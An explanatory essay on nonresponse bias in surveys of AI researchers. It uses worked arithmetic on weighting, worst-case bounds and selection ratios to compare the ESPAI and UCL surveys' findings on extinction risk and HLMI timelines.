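The ICLR survey makes one part of the criticism of ESPAI more believable. Machine-learning researchers can differ greatly in how readily they answer surveys, and those close to a subject may answer far more often than others. But being close to peer review did not mean taking one side on it. The criticism of ESPAI also requires that people engaged with the future of AI lean towards early dates and high risks. The 9% and 5% medians for extinction suggest such a lean on risk, but the published comparisons don't measure whether there is one on dates.

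The ICLR survey's invitation list also left out some people with strong views. Among the authors who answered, 28% said they sometimes avoid submitting to conferences that publish rejected papers and their reviews, as ICLR does. Researchers who always avoid such conferences would not have been on the list unless they had another role at ICLR. The survey found over 80% support for publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but some of the strongest opponents may not have been invited.

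## Correcting for nonresponse and estimating how large the error could be

Nobody knows what most of the people who did not respond to ESPAI think, but analysts can weight the answers to correct for known differences between the respondents and the invitation list. They can also calculate how wrong a result would be if the non-respondents held different opinions.

### How weighting works

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 researchers whether they agree with some statement, and academics answer twice as often as company staff.

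| | Academics | Company staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Agreed | 60 (50%) | 10 (25%) | 70 (44%) |
| Share of the list | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Share of respondents | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.8 | 1.6 | |

A group's weight is its share of the list divided by its share of respondents. Each academic counts as 0.8 of a person and each company employee as 1.6, so the weighted share who agree is

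(0.8 × 60 + 1.6 × 10) ÷ 160 = 40%

The corrected result is what the survey would have found if both groups had answered at the same rate. The correction slightly reduces precision because a few people count for more. The 160 weighted answers are about as precise as 143 unweighted ones.

The calculation assumes that the 40 company employees who answered think like the 360 who did not, and that the same is true of the academics. Suppose instead that, within both groups, people who agree are twice as likely to answer as people who disagree. The same 160 answers would then mean that only 200 academics and about 57 company employees on the list agree, or 26% of everyone on it. The unweighted result of 44% would be 18 points too high, and weighting by employer would remove only four of those points. It can't remove the rest, because that error arises among people who have the same kind of employer.

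Weighting removes only the bias linked to the traits used to set the weights, so it corrects little if those traits, like citations, are only weakly related to forecasts.

### Whether the published surveys use weights

Grace and colleagues describe no weighting for nonresponse in the 2023 ESPAI. They weighted the two question formats equally, but each person still counted about the same because 875 people forecast HLMI in one format and 837 in the other. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, weights its panel for employment at top AI labs and ties to effective altruism.

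Weighting ESPAI by the traits its team looked up would probably move the forecast date for HLMI by only about a year, judging by the corrections for region and employer calculated earlier.

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis gets a much later date for full automation from the same 2023 answers, but it does not correct for nonresponse. The table shows the years by which each analysis gives a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of full automation.

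| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, tasks and occupations combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues' own date for a 50% chance of automating all occupations is 2116, slightly later than in Adamczewski's rerun.)

Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations until both sets counted equally. This does not correct for who chose to respond. He combined the two sets partly because readers tend to pick one. Of seven articles that cited either date from the preprint, six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

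Adamczewski also took the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean used in the original method, although he has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. His other change, fitting curves that pass exactly through each person's three answers, hardly affected the result. So the analysts' choices moved the 50% date by 26 years with the same respondents. Adamczewski released his code with the data, so anyone can add nonresponse weights.

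### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the people who did not answer. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, and the response rate was 15%. If no non-respondent shares that view, its share among everyone the emails reached is

0.15 × 38 = 5.7%

and if every non-respondent shares it, the figure is

5.7 + 85 = 90.7%

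The distance between the two bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 percentage points. The sampling error for 2,778 people is only about two points either way.

The same method puts the average probability of HLMI by 2047 between 7.5% and 92.5%. The median date has no worst-case bound if fewer than half of the people surveyed answer. The 85% who didn't answer could all expect HLMI next year or all think it will never arrive, and in either case their answer would be the median.

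If more than half of the people on a list respond, their answers limit where the median for the whole list can be, however the others would have answered. With the response rate r written as a fraction, that median can be no later than the respondents' (50 ÷ r)th percentile and no earlier than their (100 − 50 ÷ r)th. Of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, only the AGI conferences had a response rate above 50%, though the philosophy conference was just two answers short of a majority. The AGI conferences' rate was 65%, so the true median for that group must lie between the 23rd and 77th percentiles of the answers received.

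The true values are unlikely to lie at the ends of these ranges. For the share to be 5.7%, a view held by 38% of respondents would have to be absent among the nearly 15,700 nonrespondents from the same conferences. But without some assumption about the nonrespondents, the survey answers can't rule out any value within the ranges.

### Why more answers do not help

Inviting more people reduces sampling error but not nonresponse bias. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) used survey data on the 2016 US presidential election to show that this bias can make an estimate from about 2.3 million answers no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 400 people.

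Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) illustrates the result with Trump voters whose chance of answering is just 0.001 lower than other people's. That sounds negligible, but 2.3 million people are only about 1% of US voters, so the average chance of answering is about 0.01. The two camps' chances are then roughly 0.0095 and 0.0105. If the electorate is evenly split, Trump's share among respondents is

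0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0105) = 47.5%

which is 2.5 points too low. A random sample of 400 has a typical error of the same size. The usual 95% margin for 2.3 million answers, however, is less than 0.1 points.

Meng's general formula is another way of writing the covariance formula for nonresponse bias:

**error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ**

Here ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the view, f is the share of the population who answered, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much opinions vary. In the election example, ρ is about −0.005, f is 0.01 and σ is 0.5, which again gives an error of −2.5 points. The number of answers affects the error only through f, so if the population grows in proportion, thousands of extra answers from an equally skewed group leave the error unchanged. According to *the law of large populations*, a talk abstract on this result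 from Cambridge Judge Business School, the bias relative to a random sample's sampling error grows with the square root of the population size. Meng concludes that more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

Bradley and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, and one run by the Census Bureau collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021, even after weighting, they overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 and 14 percentage points respectively. A more carefully recruited online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came much closer to the official figures.

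The 2023 ESPAI has about half the margin of error of the 2022 edition. But if worried researchers were overrepresented to the same degree in both years, the two surveys are equally biased, and the smaller margin of error is more misleading.

### The selection ratio

In the election example, other voters are about 1.1 times as likely to answer as Trump voters. This number is the selection ratio, k, which is how many times as likely people with one view are to answer as people with the opposite view. Readers can choose a ratio they find believable and calculate what it implies, which is more informative than a worst-case bound.

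Suppose a quarter of 1,000 researchers hold a view, and they are twice as likely to answer as the rest. If 20% of the 250 and 10% of the other 750 answer, the survey gets 50 answers from people who hold the view and 75 from people who don't, so the view's share among respondents is 40%. Selection has doubled the odds, from 250:750 to 50:75. To work backwards from a respondent share p, we divide the odds by k, which gives

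**population share = p ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))**

The table applies this to an illustrative figure of 40% and to several results from the 2023 ESPAI. In each row, k is the response rate among people who hold the stated view divided by the response rate among people who don't.

| View | Respondents | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical view | 40% | 31% | 25% | 18% |
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
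| At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 58% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 70% | 61% | 54% | 44% |
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 80% | 75% | 67% |

If people who hold the hypothetical view are instead half as likely to answer as people who don't, its true share is 57%.

A majority of respondents is also a majority of the list as long as k is less than p ÷ (1 − p). The majority who give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would disappear if k reached about 1.4, so the claim that the typical researcher gives 5% is rather fragile. The majority for more safety research would remain until k reached about 2.3, and the majority concerned about false information until k reached about 6.

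Even a modest ratio causes much more error than sampling does. At k = 1.5, the 38% in the second row is nine points too high, which is about as far off as a random sample of 25 people would typically be.

Comparisons between years are safer, provided that k stays the same. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If k were 2 in both years, the true shares would be 32% and 23%, which is still a clear fall. Selection alone could explain the change only if k dropped by a third in a little over a year, such as from 1.5 to 1. That could have happened, since ChatGPT may have changed which researchers found the topic interesting.

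### Applying the ratio to dates

Half of the people on the list expect HLMI before the true median date and half expect it after. If the early half are k times as likely to answer, they make up k ÷ (1 + k) of respondents, so the true median lies at that percentile of the respondents' dates. This is the 60th percentile if k is 1.5, the 67th if k is 2, and the 75th if k is 3.

Adamczewski reports that, among people asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the 15th percentile of the raw answers was 7 years, the median 20 and the 85th percentile 50. The values in the table for k between 1.5 and 3 are estimates that assume the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve between the median and the 85th percentile.

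| Selection ratio | Percentile of respondents' dates | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 50th | 20 | 2043 |
| 1.5 | 60th | about 25 | about 2048 |
| 2 | 67th | about 29 | about 2052 |
| 3 | 75th | about 36 | about 2059 |
| 5.7 | 85th | 50 | 2073 |

People tend to answer in round numbers, so the exact percentiles may well be 25, 30 and 40 years. Anyone can check by sorting the answers in the public data.

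A selection ratio of 2 would therefore put the median about nine years too early. The gap between the two question formats is larger, with the median answer putting the even chance 20 years away in one and 40 years away in the other. Shifting the median by 20 years would take a selection ratio between 3 and 4.

This method works only for medians of individual answers and can't be used directly on the published date of 2047. That date comes from averaged probabilities, and an average depends on how far apart people's answers are as well as on their order. Suppose half of the respondents give HLMI by 2047 an 80% chance and the other half 20%, for an average of 50%. If the first half were twice as likely to answer, they are only a third of the list, and the true average is

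(80 + 2 × 20) ÷ 3 = 40%

A drop of ten points on the published curve moves the date by five years or more. To estimate the shift properly, an analyst would have to reweight every respondent's curve and average the curves again.

The percentile method works for Adamczewski's combined curve because the curve follows the median respondent. That respondent gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter of respondents give less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. If people who gave the higher probabilities were three times as likely to answer, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the responses, or 1%. If they were a third as likely, it would be 60%. This threefold difference in response rates changes the result a lot because researchers disagree so much about the date.

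### Which ratios are plausible

Readers of the 2023 results argued about this in an online discussion. One critic of the survey shared the suspicion that unconcerned researchers had not responded. The critic mentioned computer science professors whose colleagues seemed less worried than ESPAI's respondents, and medical journals that ask for survey response rates of at least 60%. These were reasons to expect a bias, but the critic did not estimate its size.

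A defender of the survey worked through the case in which worried researchers are three times as likely to answer, so that a result of 40% would really be about 20%. He thought a ratio of 3 implausible and said that even 2 would surprise him. The invitation described the topic only as progress in AI, which gave people little reason to select themselves by their views on risk. The largest measured ratios, such as those between academics and company staff, were around 1.5. He therefore thought the true share might be 30% or 50%, which is almost exactly what the formula gives for a ratio of 1.5 in either direction.

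He also appealed to what statisticians call the piranha problem. Whether somebody answers an email depends on workload, money, seniority, mood and many other things. If an opinion only loosely connected to the invitation could double the response rate, dozens of other traits should have effects just as large, and people's behaviour doesn't vary enough for all of those effects to exist.

The defender's argument is the stronger of the two, but 1.5 is not a safe upper limit. It comes from traits that have little to do with the subject. A trait closely tied to opinions on AI risk had a larger ratio in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where people with ties to effective altruism were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. That is a selection ratio of

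(28 ÷ 72) ÷ (14 ÷ 86) = 2.4

These people were joining a long-running panel about AI, so their interest in the subject probably affected their decision to take part more than it would for a 16-minute survey with a vague invitation.

A selection ratio of 2.4 for a group also implies a smaller ratio for an opinion, because most people with the opinion are outside the group. Suppose 90% of the people with such ties hold some view, compared with 35% of everyone else. The view's share is then 43% among invitees and 50% among respondents, a selection ratio of 1.4. For ESPAI's questions about risk, ratios up to about 1.5 therefore seem quite believable, and 2 seems possible. A ratio of 3 would need a mechanism that nobody has identified. There is less evidence for questions about dates, because the trait comparisons cover either groups with similar forecasts or traits whose link to forecasts is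 unknown.

### Designs that would measure the ratio

Organisers could replace these guesses with an estimate by offering a random sample of the list much more money to respond. The critic in the online discussion suggested inviting about 4,000 people and offering each $100. One of ESPAI's organisers replied that they had already tried $100 and that, if anything, the larger payment had lowered the response rate. Grace and colleagues publish no figures for that trial, so we can't tell whether the drop was more than chance. Highly paid researchers may also see little difference between $50 and $100, so a useful experiment probably needs a larger gap.

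Suppose the organisers offer $500 to 500 randomly chosen people and $50 to everyone else. At $50, 15% answer and 40% of them hold some view. At $500, 60% answer and 30% hold it. The estimate then takes four steps, here for every 100 people offered $500:

1. Sixty people answer, and 18 of them hold the view.
2. About 15 of the 60 would have answered for $50, including 6 who hold the view.
3. The other 45 answered only because of the larger payment, and 12 of them (27%) hold the view.
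4. If the 40 who still did not answer resemble those 45, about 11 of them hold it too, which makes 29% of the whole list.

The ordinary survey's 40% would then be 11 points too high, which corresponds to a selection ratio of about 1.7. Step 4 is still an assumption, but the worst-case bounds narrow to 18% and 58%, compared with 6% and 91% for the ordinary survey. The method also assumes that anyone who would answer for $50 would answer for $500, and that the money doesn't change their answers. The 300 larger payments would cost $150,000, more than ESPAI's usual budget for rewards, but organisers would not have to repeat the experiment in every edition.

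AI Impacts may already have the data to do this on a small scale, by comparing the forecasts of the paid and unpaid groups in its 2023 payment test. If the paid group expected HLMI later or worried less, payment brought in people whom an unpaid survey misses. But AI Impacts offered the unpaid group payment after only a few days, and may have received too few answers before then to detect a moderate difference.

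Randomly varying the invitation would test selection by topic more directly. Half of the list could receive an email about "the future of AI progress" and the other half an email about a general survey of AI researchers, with the same payment and questionnaire. If the two groups gave similar forecasts, that would suggest that interest in the future of AI has little effect on who answers. The test needs many respondents, because even with 1,400 answers in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four percentage points on a question that divides people evenly.

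A conference could come closest to measuring the ratio directly by adding one forecasting question to its registration form. Nearly all attendees have to fill in the form, so few would be missing even if the question were optional. The organisers of a longer survey could then ask the same question and compare their respondents from that conference with everyone who registered. If 25% of registrants and 40% of those respondents expected HLMI within 20 years, the selection ratio for that question would be 2.

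## Judging two large surveys that gave different pictures of researcher opinion

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree about how much the field worries about human extinction. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. About eight months later, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published this result under a headline suggesting that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat.

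Neither result is a date for HLMI, but when two timeline surveys disagree, readers also have to work out whether the surveys reached different people or asked different questions.

### How the UCL team ran its survey

O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them. They took articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The 43,325 articles had 165,226 different authors, nearly eight times as many names as AI Impacts collected for the 2023 ESPAI.

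The team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector often use it. Researchers can be on the list without having a paper accepted by a conference. But the list also includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI.

The team randomly selected 99,516 of these authors and sent them an invitation and two reminders between 20 June and 22 July 2024. It offered no payment. Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers the 4,260 who finished and also clicked "yes" on a consent form.

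The team therefore left out 1,058 finished surveys, or 20%. The consent form may be the reason, because survey software can send someone who clicks "no" straight to the last page and record the survey as finished. Leaving out those surveys would not have removed any opinions. The team does not report how many surveys it excluded for this reason.

Of the 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. 75% said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20% said it somewhat did. Women made up 18%. Respondents worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), and 29% lived in the European Union. The questionnaire was only in English, which may have discouraged some people, although everyone on the list had published in English.

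### What the UCL respondents answered

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Only 9% of respondents thought the risks were greater. Their top three concerns from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, which were also the public's top three.

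The 3% figure comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then revised the scheme and sorted all the answers into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. The table shows the most common worries and those closest to existential risk.

| Worry | Share of answers |
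|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people therefore named existential risk. The share was similar in academia and industry, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, so a shortage of company staff among the respondents would have changed it little. But company staff were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

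The survey also asked about AGI without defining it, and 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

### The dispute between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues object mainly to the questions in ESPAI. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Respondents can't describe the risk in their own terms. The UCL team also points out that AI Impacts, which runs the series, focuses on existential risk. In the first report on its own survey, quoted by Tech Brew, the team wrote that researchers' views are "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

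This criticism is partly wrong, because ESPAI also includes questions about more ordinary risks, and AI Impacts says that half of the respondents saw these before any mention of extinction. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that disinformation and deepfakes were among the risks that worried the 2023 respondents most, which is close to what the UCL team found. But the objection to the extinction question itself deserves an answer, because how people are asked for a small probability can enormously change the number they give.

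AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some respondents first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. It adds that it knows of only one such result and that ESPAI respondents who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons not to replace 5% with a tiny number, but they don't show that 5% is a stable estimate, since nobody appears to have tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

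AI Impacts objects mainly to how the UCL team recruited and counted its respondents. Its *FAQ* says that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI, and that the team wasn't transparent about how it selected the population. It adds that the team apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys and did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias.

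The complaint about transparency is now only partly fair. O'Donovan and colleagues' March 2026 paper, published five months after the *FAQ*, gives the website, categories and dates. It doesn't explain whether the 43,325 articles were all those posted in these categories or a selection, so an outsider may still be unable to rebuild the list. The paper mentions AI Impacts' comparison in a footnote as an interesting response but doesn't answer it point by point.

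Both teams also had their own views. The UCL researchers are openly sceptical of the attention that AI safety researchers give to existential risk, and they present the 3% as a corrective to it. But they also reported that researchers and the public largely agreed about harms, although they had expected the two groups to differ markedly. A team's outlook is a reason to read its questions closely, but we can't infer from it whether a result is wrong, or in which direction.

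### The same checks on both surveys

| Check | 2023 ESPAI | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| People it can describe | Authors at large AI venues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, including people who apply or study AI in other fields |
| List | One year of papers at six venues | About four years of papers in four categories |
| People invited | Everyone with a known address | Random selection of 99,516 |
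| Encouragement | $50, advance notice, four reminders | Two reminders, no payment |
| Topic given in the invitation | "The future of AI progress" | Not reported |
| Test for nonresponse bias | Traits of non-respondents, answers by prior thought | None reported |
| Weighting for nonresponse | None reported | None reported |

The UCL list is better for studying the field broadly defined, and ESPAI's is better for studying people who publish at the main AI conferences. If the target is people who work mostly on AI, a quarter of the UCL respondents fall outside it. Excluding them would have little effect on the main result. Even if everyone who named existential risk were among the remaining 75%, their share would rise only from 3.4% to about 4.5% (3.4 ÷ 0.75).

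Because the UCL team drew on a longer publication period, some of its email addresses were more than four years old by the time of the invitation. The paper doesn't report how many emails bounced. If a fifth did, the 4,260 respondents were 5.4% of the people the team could have reached.

The two published response rates also count different people. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, and call it similar to the 8% in an earlier survey of AI scientists. AI Impacts' figure of 4% counts only the people in the final analysis. AI Impacts also excludes bounced emails from ESPAI's denominator but not from UCL's. The next table uses the number of addresses as the denominator for both surveys.

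| Stage | 2023 ESPAI | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Finished | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 13.8% | 4.3% |

ESPAI still did better, by a factor of about two at the start and three at the end. Payment, the reminders and the shorter list of more recent authors may all have contributed.

ESPAI's greatest advantage is that AI Impacts tested for nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection but did not test for it. They compared British respondents only with other respondents, which they needed to do for their comparison with the British public.

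The team could still test for nonresponse bias with little effort. The articles show where many authors work, so it could check whether only 8% of respondents worked in China because few of the invited authors did, or because those authors seldom replied. It could also publish its invitation, since an email from a centre for responsible innovation may appeal more to researchers who care about AI's effects on society. Critics of ESPAI similarly suspect that AI Impacts' name attracts people who worry about extinction.

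AI Impacts has the stronger case on recruitment and testing, but differences in these areas may or may not explain the gap between 58% and 3%.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Suppose that 1,000 researchers all answer both surveys, so there is no nonresponse at all.

| Researchers | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | Extinction |
| 550 | 5% | Misuse, misinformation, jobs and so on |
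| 420 | 1% | Misuse, misinformation, jobs and so on |

When asked ESPAI's question, 58% of them give at least a 5% chance and the median is 5%, but only 3% name extinction when asked UCL's question. Both published results could therefore be right about the same people. Lena, the imaginary language-model researcher, might belong to the middle group. She gives a catastrophe a 5% chance but names faked election videos as her greatest worry, because she expects to see some this year.

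Real respondents also combine hope and fear in this way. Among the 2023 ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

We can also calculate what would be needed for the choice of respondents to explain the gap alone. If the two questions measured the same opinion, the odds of holding it would be 58 to 42 in one survey and 3.4 to 96.6 in the other:

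(58 ÷ 42) ÷ (3.4 ÷ 96.6) ≈ 39

Differences in who responded could explain the whole gap between the two surveys only if worried researchers were more than six times as likely as others to answer ESPAI and less than a sixth as likely to answer the UCL survey. The largest selection ratio measured in any of these surveys is about 2.4, for people with ties to effective altruism in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. So nearly all of the gap must come from the questions rather than the respondents.

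The surveys differ in how they group risks, as well as in whether they asked for a probability or a worry. AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad outcomes" and about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and concedes that it isn't clear which catastrophes respondents had in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction. A researcher who fears that a government will use AI to seize permanent power could include that in a 5% answer to ESPAI, while the UCL coders would probably have filed the same fear under malicious use or concentration of power.

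The 3% also depends on how finely the UCL team divided its categories. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and human disempowerment to existential risk gives 12%, or slightly less if some answers had two of these labels. That is more than any single category in the table, but most respondents still named something else. The 12% would overstate concern about catastrophe, because the larger group includes vague answers, such as one that called AGI the most interesting worry. Other categories also grow when combined, and malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together made up nearly 25% of answers.

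This finding is hard to overturn even though the survey's response rate was low. If people whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 1.7%. The ESPAI majority who give at least a 5% chance would disappear if they were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, even though ESPAI's response rate was more than three times as high. Some of the UCL survey's results are also fragile, since the 51% majority who call AGI inevitable would disappear if they were 5% more likely to answer than other people.

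The UCL result therefore supports the statement that few researchers have extinction as their main worry. It does not support the headline about researchers being unconcerned, because someone whose main worry is something else may still take extinction seriously. The ESPAI result is good evidence that many researchers see a real chance of disaster, but not that they think about it more than about misinformation or jobs. AI Impacts agrees, saying that researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues.

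### Applying this to timeline surveys

The two published results leave half of the obvious comparison empty.

| List | At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | Existential risk is the greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 58% | Unknown |
| UCL | Unknown | 3% |

Comparing the two surveys' answers to the same question would show the combined effect of the lists, the people who answered and the eight months between the surveys, while comparing answers to both questions within one survey would show the effect of the question. Neither comparison is possible yet because each survey asked only its own question. The UCL team could fill one more cell with very little extra work by adding ESPAI's question to its next survey, or AI Impacts could do so by adding UCL's open question to ESPAI. Each team could show the two questions in random order, in case answering one affects the answer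 to the other.

Organisers of timeline surveys can do the same by sending an existing HLMI question to a different list. The UCL survey can't provide this check on ESPAI's date of 2047, because its respondents said whether they thought AGI was inevitable, not when they expected it to arrive.

Wording is the first thing to compare when two surveys give different dates but share no question. Within ESPAI alone, the dates for automating all tasks and automating all occupations are 69 years apart.

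Two teams asking the same question could still get medians about nine years apart if people who expect HLMI early were twice as likely as others to answer one survey but not the other.
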